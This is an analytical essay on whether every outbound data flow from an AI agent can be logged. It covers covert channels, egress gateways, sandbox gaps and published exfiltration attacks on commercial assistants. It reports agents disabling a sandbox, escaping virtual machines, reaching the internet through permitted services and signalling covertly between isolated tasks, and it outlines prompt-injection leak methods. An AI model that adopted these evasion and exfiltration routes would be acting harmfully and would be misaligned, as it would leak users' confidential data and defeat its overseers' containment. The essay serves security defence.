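# Can Every Outbound Data Flow from an AI Agent Be Accounted For?

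## What accounting for every outbound flow would mean

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools, read data and act on the results. Companies give agents access to mail, source code, customer files and databases so that they can do useful work. Much of that data is confidential, and most agents can also reach the outside world by fetching web pages, calling other companies' services and writing messages. Security engineers use the word egress for data leaving a defined boundary by any route. Operators usually monitor egress by passing an agent's outbound requests through a gateway, which checks and logs each one. An operator with such a log may want to claim that it shows everything that left.

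A small example shows what that statement involves. Suppose a company runs a payroll agent that reads confidential salary records. Landlords and lenders write in to ask whether an employee earns enough for a flat or a loan. The agent may answer each request only once, with the single word "approved" or "refused". It has no browser or mail account, and every reply goes through a gateway and into a log. It is hard to think of a useful agent with more restricted output, yet even here the operator's statement is difficult to support.

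### What an agent is made of, and where it ends

The model is a large set of numerical weights that turns text into more text. Engineers call the software around it the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists the usual parts: a catalogue of tools, a manager that selects which text the model receives, a memory that lasts from one session to the next, a loop that keeps the system running after its first answer, safety limits and an auditable record of events. Without tools, the model can neither perceive nor change anything outside its window of text. All of this runs on a host machine with files, a clock and a network connection, which the agent often shares with other programs.

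*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as an envelope that excludes the model's weights and the environment the agent works on, and says that the boundary "is not always sharp". The larger problem for counting outbound flows is that several boundaries are reasonable and each gives a different count. If the operator of the payroll agent draws the boundary around the model alone, every tool call is an outbound flow, including the query to the salary database. If the boundary is around the company's own machines and the model runs on an outside provider's servers, each salary the agent reads leaves the company in the text that the harness sends to the model. If the boundary also includes the provider, the only outbound flows are the replies to landlords.

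Companies move this line for reasons that have little to do with accounting. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company first ran all of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). When the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out the local tool servers, partly because they were harder to audit inside. Anthropic judges that moving the loop reduced security only slightly, since the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. But a log of traffic entering and leaving the virtual machine now covers less of the agent than it used to. The virtual machine also prevented customers' own security monitoring software from seeing what happened inside it.

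One workable approach is to define the boundary by what the agent can affect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, draws an "action boundary" through the interfaces an agent uses to reach protected resources: file access, command execution, network communication and changes to stored state. It treats everything the model produces as untrusted until something outside the model has checked it. This boundary seems the right place for a log, but how detailed the entries should be remains open. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that some agents operate web pages by clicks and keystrokes, and that sensible rules are hard to write at that level. Someone reading a complete log of those clicks may still have little idea what data was sent.

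### When something has left

In security theory, information about a secret has left if what an outsider sees varies with the secret. This definition is wider than the everyday one, in which data leaves when somebody sends a file. An operator using the everyday definition would search the log for salaries, find none, and consider the check complete.

Cohen (1977), in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, gave this idea a precise form. Write s for the secret, e for everything else about the starting situation, and O(s, e) for all that the outsider observes. The system can transmit information about s if, for some e, there are two possible values s and s′ such that

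O(s, e) ≠ O(s′, e).

In other words, the test is whether the outsider could notice if only the secret changed and everything else stayed the same. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so for an agent the test compares the probability of each observation. By this test, the payroll agent transmits information about salaries every time it does its job. The reply "approved" doesn't state the salary, but it is useful to the landlord only because it depends on the salary. The company has authorised that dependence, and security engineers call this kind of exception declassification. The accounting question concerns any dependence beyond what the company authorised.

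Under Cohen's definition, information can flow without anything moving, which is easy to miss if one pictures a flow as a travelling file. If a program overwrites a field only when the secret is "true", an outsider who finds the field unchanged learns that the secret is "false". Similarly, a landlord who gets no reply may learn something, and a log of sent messages has no entry for it. Cohen also stresses that the test compares different runs, just as in information theory the amount a channel transmits depends on the whole range of possible messages, not on the contents of one. This is awkward for a log, because it records only what happened in one run, and the question is what the outsider would have seen if the salaries had been different.

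An operator also has to apply the test to everything the outsider receives, taken together, because testing messages one at a time can miss a leak. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) gives an example in which a transmission is statistically independent of the secret on its own, but depends on it once the observer also has a second transmission.

The definition also implies that a source with only one possible value conveys nothing. Cohen shows how restricting the starting situation removes flows. If a number lies between 0 and 7, for example, dividing it by 20 and dropping the remainder always gives 0, so the result reveals nothing about the number. Anthropic applies a similar idea when it keeps credentials out of the sandbox (the restricted space in which the agent's code runs), because the agent cannot send out credentials it never received. The payroll company could likewise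 give the agent only the salary that a request concerns. The reply could not then depend on anyone else's pay, provided the agent keeps no memory of earlier requests.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this difficulty. A customer hands private data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote and owns. The service needs the data to do its work, and the customer wants to be sure that it passes nothing to its owner. If the service does its work badly, the customer has the wrong outputs as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

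Lampson listed ways a service could leak data. A service with a memory can keep the data until the service's owner next calls it. It can write to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can also hide data in the bill, because the owner must get a copy. Lampson thought a suitably restricted bill format would limit this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A service with only read access to certain files can still signal through the locks that stop two programs from using a file at once. A service can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can observe as a change in speed.

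He sorted these routes into three classes. Storage channels use operating system state that the service can change and an outside program can read. Legitimate channels are those the service is supposed to use, such as the bill. Covert channels, in his usage, are those never meant to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine.

Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson dismissed that as impractical. His weaker rule lets a confined program call others if each of them is either trusted or also confined. Likewise, when an agent uses an outside company's tool, the agent's operator must either trust the company or find a way to confine its server.

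For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. For example, the customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or reject the job. Masking the payroll agent's reply would mean having ordinary code compare the salary with a threshold and produce the reply. That would work, but the company would then hardly need a language model, since people use agents largely for judgements that nobody has reduced to a rule. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) similarly argues that a customer who can check only whether the bill looks roughly plausible can no longer guarantee confinement, and can at best put an upper limit on the leak.

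Lampson set an even stricter requirement for the operating system, which had to guard against every possible leak by enumerating all the channels and blocking each one. He wrote that the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", but that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as a sufficient list and argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible. That argument therefore depends on a list that he did not expect anyone to prove complete.

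In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls having just proved that an experimental security kernel, the protected core of an operating system, obeyed a formal model of who may read and write what. The kernel's designer then explained that a highly classified process could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but it dealt with access, and the quota let the two processes communicate without breaking the access rules.

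### Covert channels, side channels and three kinds of sender

Terms have changed since 1973. Millen notes that people now count both storage channels and timing channels as covert, and treat the misuse of Lampson's legitimate channels as information hiding. In later sections, a covert channel is a route not intended for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines a covert channel as one that two cooperating entities use to violate the security policy without exceeding their access rights. Because the entities stay within those rights, permission checks do not catch them.

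A side channel leaks information by accident of the design, without a cooperating sender. NIST's *side channel* entry describes an attacker who infers a secret by observing, for example, a program's execution time, memory or power consumption. Suppose the payroll agent takes longer to reply about high salaries because they trigger an extra lookup. A landlord who times the replies can use the delay as a side channel to infer that a salary is high. If the model deliberately delays its replies so that someone outside can read the delays, the same quantity becomes a covert channel, and the model chooses what information to send. Making every reply take equally long would close both channels.

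So it matters who or what is sending the data. A careless agent discloses data by mistake, or while trying too hard to finish a task. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete their assigned work. In the payroll case, the agent would typically slip by mentioning the employee's actual salary while trying to explain a refusal helpfully. The gateway easily stops that message because it is neither of the two permitted words and nobody has tried to disguise it.

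In a prompt injection attack, an outsider wants particular data and has prepared a place to receive it. The term covers text in the data an agent reads that acts on the model as an instruction, such as a sentence planted in a landlord's request. In one internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving a coding agent a doctored prompt, and the agent sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. In this case the instruction came through the user, so the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result steers an agent in this way, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. *Silent Egress* (2026) judges leaks by observed network traffic because an agent can give away data through its tool calls while its visible text looks clean.

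The last kind of sender is an adversarial model, which an analyst assumes will choose its outputs to get information out unnoticed, without an outside attacker steering it. This assumption is for testing a defence and need not describe any existing model. In a borderline payroll case, either word would pass review, and the model might choose between them based on something else in the records. The message would be permitted and the log entry accurate, but information would have left that the company never authorised. In practice, such a model can be hard to distinguish from one that is merely overeager. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under evaluation communicated through unauthorised channels and gained internet access, in pursuit of actions at odds with their assigned tasks.

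*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that controls at the action boundary should hold whether the cause is a model error, outside manipulation or a misaligned objective. This is sound advice for building controls, but an operator interpreting a log has to say what kind of sender the conclusion assumes. A search that finds no recognisable salaries is decent evidence against a careless leak, but almost no evidence against a leak by an adversarial model.

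### Three completeness claims

"We know everything that left" can stand for any of three statements, which differ greatly in strength:

1. The log holds every action of a listed kind.
2. Nothing left except what the log holds.
3. At most b bits left by routes outside the log.

To establish that the log holds every listed action, an operator needs an explicit list, a log that the agent cannot alter, and complete mediation, which means that no request can bypass the checking component. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the checking to be spread over several gateways, provided that together they cover all security-relevant actions before these take effect. This engineering is demanding but familiar, and other people can inspect and attack the result. It looks achievable for the payroll agent, which has a single outlet, but it protects against less than one might hope. The same paper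 classifies eleven real attacks on agents by the security principles they violated. All eleven involved a failure to control information flow, and only three involved a failure of complete mediation. These were selected cases, so the ratio doesn't show how common each failure is, but in most of them the leak did not require a request to bypass the check.

The claim that nothing else left is different in kind, because it denies that any other route exists. Proving it requires a full account of what outsiders can observe, and an argument that nothing in that account, apart from the recorded messages, varies with the secret in any possible run. Researchers call the general property noninterference. Cohen did this for a toy system with two operations by showing that neither could carry private information to a non-private place, so no sequence of them could. An agent has no such short list of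 well-understood operations. Schroeder de Witt observes that learned agents generally have no complete specification of their behaviour, so a proof would have to rest on the machinery around the model. Even where the claim is true, it means only that the log holds every message, and what each message gave away is a separate question, as the borderline "approved" shows.

Claiming that at most b bits left by other routes follows Lampson's less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage but limit it. The US government's control on covert channel analysis likewise calls for organisations to identify potential covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, according to csf.tools' *SC-31* page. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* explains that measuring these channels helps an organisation work out how much information can leak before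 it does harm. The control is not in any of the standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems, so few operators will have made such an estimate unless something else required them to.

Calculating a limit on the flow can be simple once the routes are known. If an outsider can distinguish N different outcomes, each outcome conveys at most log₂ N bits. A hundred replies, each either "approved" or "refused", have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so their wording carries at most 100 bits. But to calculate a limit for routes outside the log, the operator still has to enumerate those routes, as Lampson did.

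A sound ceiling may also fail to limit the damage. Schroeder de Witt argues that a capable sender who shares enough background knowledge with the receiver can use a tiny allowance to send the single most harmful fact, and that in the extreme case one bit may be enough. An ordinary program has no tendency to pick that fact over any other part of the record. How much protection b gives therefore depends on the secret. If 5,000 employees each have one of about a thousand possible salaries, the whole table comes to roughly 50,000 bits, and a ceiling of 100 bits protects nearly all of it. But whether one particular director earns more than a rival's offer is a single bit, which the same ceiling does not protect at all.

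## Gateways, allow-lists and offline environments

Of the three completeness claims, a gateway most directly supports the claim that the log holds every action of a listed kind. To see how far that support goes, suppose the payroll company also requires its agent to check a public company register to confirm that a landlord's firm exists before replying to the landlord. The agent runs a short program that fetches one page from the register's website. The request passes through several pieces of software on its way out, and each can record something different about it.

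### One request on its way out

To run the program, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments as text, and the harness carries out the instruction. The harness can log the tool, the arguments and the time. This gives the operator a good record of the request but a poorer record of what happens next, because a running program can open any number of connections without going back through the harness.

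The program runs inside a sandbox, often a small virtual machine called a microVM. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) points out that a microVM protects the host machine but does nothing by itself to stop the code inside from sending data to an outside server. Tuttle's employer, the cloud company Vercel, rents out sandboxes in which the host redirects name lookups and ordinary outbound connections through a firewall outside the microVM, whether or not the program cooperates. If an operator instead relies on each program's settings to send traffic to the gateway, a program can ignore those settings, and its traffic leaves unlogged unless something else blocks it.

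The program has only the register's name and needs a numeric address to connect, so it sends the name to a resolver, a server that translates names into addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS). If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it forwards the query, which can reach a server controlled by the name's owner. A lookup can therefore reveal information to an outsider before the program connects to any website. The resolver can log each name and the time of the lookup, but a gateway that handles only web traffic will have no record of it. Vercel's firewall applies the same list of permitted names to lookups as to connections.

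When the program opens its connection, the gateway compares the destination with the allow-list. Vercel explains that a handful of numeric addresses serve thousands of websites, so a rule based on addresses can't tell those sites apart. Its firewall therefore reads the hostname, which the program sends unencrypted in the handshake that starts a connection over TLS, the protocol that encrypts nearly all web traffic. The firewall checks this name against the permitted names and the address against the permitted ranges. If the policy doesn't allow the connection, the firewall refuses it before the program can send any data.

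This check can fail in ordinary ways. Vercel's sandboxes have unrestricted internet access until the developer sets a policy. Tuttle mentions empty allow-lists that let everything through, and hostnames that the policy checker and the proxy interpret differently. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its page-fetching tool checked only the beginning of an address, so an attacker could register an address that passed for a trusted one.

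The gateway can record more after this point if it decrypts the traffic. Vercel's firewall normally passes permitted traffic through still encrypted, so a log made there can include the hostname, address, time and amount of data, but not which page the program asked for or what it sent with the request. Cloudflare (2026), another cloud company, offers a gateway that decrypts. It creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, and the programs in that sandbox accept the authority's certificates as proof of a website's identity. The gateway can then present itself as the register's website, read the request, and open a second encrypted connection to the real site.

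Decrypting traffic allows a far better log, but the log may then contain confidential data, and anyone who breaks into the gateway can read the traffic. Vercel notes that the usual gateway for filtering by hostname handles only web requests and breaks other protocols, including those of some common databases. Vercel's own firewall decrypts traffic only for destinations that the developer selects.

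Even a gateway that decrypts traffic may keep a log that differs from what was sent. Some gateways add a password or key to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so that the agent never holds the credential. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, works this way. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a flaw in it. The software recorded which destinations a developer had approved but did not check them again on later runs. An attacker who got a malicious update into a third-party add-on could redirect requests to their own server, and Docker would attach the developer's key. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, and Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026. Until then, the security logs did not show that Docker had added a key, so an operator could have had an accurate record of what the agent sent but no record that the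 key had left.

### The 1972 test for a checking mechanism

Engineers have had a test for mechanisms of this kind since 1972, when a panel advising the US Air Force produced the Anderson report. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that the attacker would be a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what that user may do. The report's test is that the mechanism carrying out these checks must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

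Agents pose much the same threat. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, recommends treating an agent as an insider, whatever its intentions, because the agent has legitimate access and the skill to misuse that access.

The requirement that the mechanism always be invoked is called complete mediation. The panel added a rule that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs count as part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Most agent systems have such programs. For instance, the harness may call the model provider directly, and monitoring software sends out its measurements. If these connections don't pass through the gateway, the operator has to verify the programs behind them to the same standard as the gateway, which I suspect few operators do.

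CoSAI wants the check to cover what the agent does with its access as well as where it connects. It cites a consumer agent that had legitimate access to a gym's booking system and used it to cancel a stranger's reservation. A gateway that checked only whether the agent was allowed to contact the gym would have let the request through and logged it correctly.

A gateway on the host resists tampering reasonably well, since code in the sandbox would have to escape before it could change the gateway. Controls within the agent's reach resist it much less. CoSAI describes a case in which a sandbox blocked Claude Code from running a forbidden program, and the agent turned the sandbox off and continued. The log needs protection too. CoSAI calls a log tamper-resistant if the agent cannot write to it, but a reader still has to trust whoever stores it. In a tamper-evident log, cryptographic links between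 entries let an outsider detect later changes. This is useful, but it cannot reveal a request that bypassed the gateway and was never logged.

Agent gateways most clearly fail the requirement to be small enough to verify. The panel judged the 200,000 to 300,000 instructions in a commercial operating system of its day far too many to verify. The code that compares a hostname with a list may be short, but it relies on the host's operating system to bring it the traffic. That system is usually Linux, whose kernel has tens of millions of lines, although any one machine uses only part of them. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a kernel flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes. In laboratory tests, the flaw also let researchers run code on the host. An attacker who could do that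 in a live system might alter the firewall or its log, even if the firewall's own code had no mistakes.

An agent gateway can nearly meet two of the requirements but is unlikely to meet the third. Its log is still good evidence, but the operator is trusting a large amount of software that nobody has completely checked.

### Routes that designers forget to count

In many published failures, data left by a route that the designers had not counted as outbound, without any breach of the gateway or the virtual machine. When Vercel announced a $1 million challenge to hackers in August 2026, it warned that one overlooked network path is enough to defeat containment.

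Name lookups are easy to overlook because people think of them as a step before communication, but a lookup itself sends data. In 2025, Claude Code needed its user's approval to run most commands, but not those on a list that its developers considered safe. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains that some of the listed commands triggered name lookups, which a prompt injection could use to send out a file's contents without the user's approval. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the official record of the flaw, attributes it to an overly broad list. The researcher reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June. MITRE's record lists no known exploitation.

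Shared services cause a different problem. An agent that writes software needs to install packages, and an operator can avoid giving it internet access by providing a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies. If the mirror lacks a package, it may fetch it from the internet, so the sandbox has no internet access itself but can reach a machine that does. OpenAI's evaluation sandboxes had such a service before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and OpenAI found that agents had also used it to communicate with one another.

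GitLab (2026) advises operators to block any routes on such a server that software builds never use. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's agents did not need to reach the server at all, because they could have asked people or other agents outside to put packages in a read-only location. This would remove the direct connection and seems the better design, but every request for a package would still be a message to whoever fulfils it.

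Any approved destination can become a relay in the same way. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that the security start-up AIR disclosed on 12 October 2026. An agent could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server contact an attacker's server and pass data to it. The filter checked only the sandbox's own connections, and the sandbox never connected to the attacker. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out. Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to work out a patch. Vercel already understood this type of gap, since Tuttle had written two months earlier that the real boundary includes every permitted destination.

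A gateway that does not decrypt traffic has to judge an encrypted connection by the site name that the sending program supplies in the handshake. One group of servers often handles many websites, so the encrypted request may name a different site, and the log would then give the wrong destination. A gateway that decrypts can compare the two names and refuse the connection if they differ.

Data can also leave through a file that another program acts on later. Suppose the payroll agent saves its notes in a folder, and the company's backup software copies that folder to an outside storage service every night. The agent has made no network request, so its gateway has nothing to log. An agent can also edit a project's settings and so change how a developer's tools behave when they later run outside the sandbox with the developer's access. Operators can reduce this risk by treating every file from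 the agent as untrusted until somebody has checked it, but they can hardly stop sharing files. As Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) explains, a virtual machine is useful only if people can see what the agent is doing and move files in and out.

Some traffic never crosses the customer's network. Model providers offer web search and page fetching as built-in functions, which run on the provider's servers. If the payroll agent used one of these to consult the register, the company's gateway would log the connection to the model provider but not the request to the register, which would start in the provider's data centre. CoSAI describes tests of nine frontier models against a hardened sandbox that permitted only the connection to the model. Some agents found a way round one of the sandbox's filters and used these functions to reach the internet. CoSAI advises treating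 the model connection as a possible way out like any other, and points to software that redirects model requests to servers under the operator's control. An operator who leaves the built-in functions on needs the provider's records as well as the gateway's.

### Taking the agent offline

Most of these gaps start with a connection that somebody left open, so an operator might prefer to have no connections. OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2026, after one of its models used a misconfigured name server to get online during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so containment matters more for them than for released products. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's most advanced models now browse and search a stored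 copy of the web while they train.

虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes the layers around this copy. Each task runs in a container, which limits the files and programs that the agent's code can reach. The container sits inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so code that breaks out of the container does not automatically control the physical server. Firewalls restrict connections around the servers. But OpenAI still needs links for measurements, logs and authentication, so the environment is not completely cut off.

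OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber, attack the environment. They tried to get online, cross internal security boundaries, and pass messages between tasks meant to be separate. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to Constantin, some agents combined several bugs to escape their virtual machines. Others found a limited path to the internet through one of the remaining links. 虎嗅网 reports that they reached a part of the measurement service that should have been closed to them and had the service visit outside addresses for them. Although OpenAI had removed web access, a permitted service could still act as a relay, much as a package mirror can.

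Agents in separate virtual machines also exchanged messages without a network or a writable shared file, using the timing of hardware that both machines shared. 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that agents also communicated through shared storage and competition for processor time, and that most of these channels were slow and hard to use. In most of the tests, researchers told the agents which kind of channel to try or gave them a protocol. In one test, they gave the agents only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents worked out the rest.

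These hints matter a good deal for predicting whether a model would do this unprompted, but much less for the claim that the log records everything that left, because any usable route outside the log undermines that claim. The messages in these tests only went from one task to another, but if either task could have sent data outside, the other could have too.

After the exercise, OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to several open-source projects that many other companies use for sandboxes, including Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker's Moby. It also began monitoring for the hidden channels between tasks. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until it has better safeguards. On 9 October, Anthropic similarly cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

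OpenAI said that its agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, and that it expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about. The Anderson panel held that a team of attackers can reveal flaws, but that a team that finds none has shown only that the system's security is unknown. That seems a little too strict here, because a search on this scale is evidence that the easy routes are gone. But this is OpenAI's account of its own test, and it doesn't amount to a complete list of routes.

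Keirstead asked why OpenAI had not made outbound traffic impossible, and said that high-security tests normally use a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. An inward-facing diode would let packages in but nothing out, including the measurements and logs that OpenAI uses to supervise its models. OpenAI would also eventually have to move the trained model out by another route.

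### Releasing the results

Even an offline agent has an outbound flow in the end, because people run agents for their results. In Vercel's example of a locked-down job, the developer starts with an open network to download the software and data, then closes every connection except the one to the model and runs the agent. Afterward, the developer opens a narrow path to a storage service, uploads the results, and closes the network completely. Even in the supposedly isolated stage, data goes out over the model connection. The results file can depend on anything the agent read, so by Cohen's test, information about the data can leave with the file.

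A training environment is no different in principle. Its main output is the trained model, whose weights depend on what happened during training. If OpenAI releases that model, customers all over the world will query it.

Going offline still makes the accounting easier. If the model also runs inside the boundary, the operator can inspect the whole result before releasing it, and an outsider can no longer time the agent's separate steps. The size of the result file also limits how much data it can carry, but that limit may be high. A one-megabyte report holds 8 million bits, enough for 160 copies of the payroll company's 50,000-bit salary table.

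## Data carried in tool arguments, links and rendered content

A request can reveal a secret even when it passes through the gateway, matches the allow-list and is logged correctly. Suppose the payroll agent saves time by looking up a landlord's firm in the company register only when it is about to approve the application. The log entry is accurate and contains only the firm's name. But anyone who can see the register's traffic, and knows that this landlord has asked about a particular tenant, learns that the tenant earns enough. If the tenant's salary had been too low, the agent would not have made the request, so by Cohen's test information has left.

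The log can't show this dependence, because an agent that checked every firm would have left an identical entry.

The attacks that security companies have published against commercial agents are usually cruder. The attacker gets the model to write confidential data into the request itself. The cases differ mainly in which software then sends the request, and this determines who has a record of it.

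### Arguments of permitted tools

To call a tool, an agent fills in arguments such as a search term, the text of an email or a file name. Each of these can reach somebody outside. The search company receives the search term, the recipient reads the email, and anybody who can list a shared folder sees the names of the files in it. A web address is an argument too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening an address sends it to the website, which commonly keeps it in a log. If a model writes an employee's salary into the address, the site's owner can read it, whatever page the site returns.

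Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack of this kind on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode in which an agent reads sources and writes a report. Users could connect it to their Gmail. Hidden instructions in an attacker's email could then lead the agent to collect personal data from other messages and open a web address containing that data. The user saw no sign of this. In Radware's repeated tests, the final version of the attack worked every time.

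As with other built-in browsing functions, the request came from OpenAI's own servers, so the customer's gateway had no record of it. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

As part of its response, OpenAI restricted the addresses that the agent could open. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes ZombieAgent, a later attack that got around this restriction. The attacker supplied a set of ready-made addresses, and the agent leaked data through its choice of which ones to open, without writing any data into them. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appear in a well-known public index or come from the user.

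OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a safeguard designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers Deep Research's searches. The design is sensible for a careless agent, but against a determined sender it works only as well as the software or the user can recognise the information.

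### Content that an app fetches on display

An agent can also send data out without calling any tool. When its reply embeds an image from a website, the app that displays the reply usually fetches the image. If the model has written confidential data into the image's address, the app sends that data to whoever runs the website. The harness records only the reply to the user. The request for the image comes from the user's browser or app, so any log of it will be on the user's device or office network.

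EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked this way. Copilot is an assistant for Microsoft's office software and can read an employee's mail and files. Ravia (2025) announced the flaw for Aim Labs, the security team that found it, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to open or click anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a case in which an outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer.

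Three defences should have prevented this. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text, but the email read like a normal request to a colleague and passed. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. Finally, the browser enforced a content security policy, an allow-list of the domains from which a page may load material. The policy permitted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other websites, and this service passed the request on to the attacker. The employee's browser had contacted only a Microsoft address, so a log of hostnames would have looked normal.

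Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Chat services can also send data out, because many of them fetch any link in a message to show a preview. Willison (2024) described how an injected instruction could make a chatbot post a link containing private data, which the preview request would then send out without a click. He noted that programs posting to Slack, a workplace chat service, can switch off previews for their own messages. The problem has grown as people have begun running agents through messaging apps. PromptArmor, a security company, found that users who controlled the agent OpenClaw through Telegram were exposed by default.

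PromptArmor found a similar flaw in OpenAI's developer platform, which displayed images when someone viewed the log of an application's replies. A developer who had blocked images in the application could still have caused the leak by opening the log to investigate a suspicious reply.

### Shared services as destinations

An allow-list names destinations, but many destinations serve thousands of unrelated customers. Suppose the payroll company lets its agent upload reports to a cloud storage service. An attacker can open an account with the same service. If the agent's code uploads a file with the attacker's key, the file goes to the attacker's account even though the domain is permitted. A gateway that doesn't decrypt traffic can't distinguish the two accounts, but the storage company's log will show which one received the file.

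The payroll company can close most of this gap with a gateway that decrypts outbound traffic. The gateway discards any key the agent supplies and attaches the company's own, so an upload can reach only the company's account. It should also check the destination folder, since some storage accounts contain public folders.

Attackers can also use a shared service as a relay, as they could with Teams in EchoLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. One click on a Microsoft link could expose emails, calendar entries and files, with Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as the relay. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 6.5 out of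 10 because the victim had to click. The US vulnerability database lists it at 7.5, a score based on the attack needing no user interaction. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that in August Varonis disclosed another Copilot leak, which involved planting false material in the assistant's long-term memory. Microsoft fixed that one on its servers too.

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The finders came from the team behind EchoLeak, which had since become part of the network security company Cato Networks. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the details. All three began with an email that the victim never opened, but a different piece of software sent the data each time:

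- In the first, the browser loaded an image, and Bing fetched it from the attacker's server.
- In the second, Copilot saved a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background processing later followed the link.
- In the third, Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox meant to have no network access, sent the data directly.

The second case is the most awkward for an operator. The agent's log would show that it created a document, which is normal for an office assistant. The request came later, from a service the customer does not run, and nobody had to view the document. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw on 17 September and the other two in November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

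Security companies found all these flaws in their own research, and several of those companies sell products that address the problem. The cases are good evidence that the routes existed, since the vendors fixed most of the flaws, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone used them. They also suggest that closing one route at a time is slow work, because Copilot gained the ability to show images, write files and run code, and each ability created a new route.

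### Inspecting the content

If an operator can't decide whether to allow a request from its destination alone, they can have software inspect its contents. The simplest method is pattern matching, which searches for text with a recognisable form, such as card numbers, passwords or the salaries in a known list. Companies have long used it to check outgoing mail and files, a practice called data loss prevention. A classifier, a model trained to score text as suspicious or harmless, can catch wording that no fixed pattern covers. An operator can also have a second language model check each request against a written policy.

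Pattern matching would catch an explicit salary such as 61,000 but miss the remark that the employee "earns comfortably more than the rent requires", which contains no figure. Summaries can be worse, because they look like a safe way to use confidential data. If the agent reports the average salary in a team of two, either member can work out what the other earns. Encoding can hide even exact values. In ShadowLeak, the model converted the personal data into another form before passing it to the browsing tool, so any check at that layer received a harmless-looking string.

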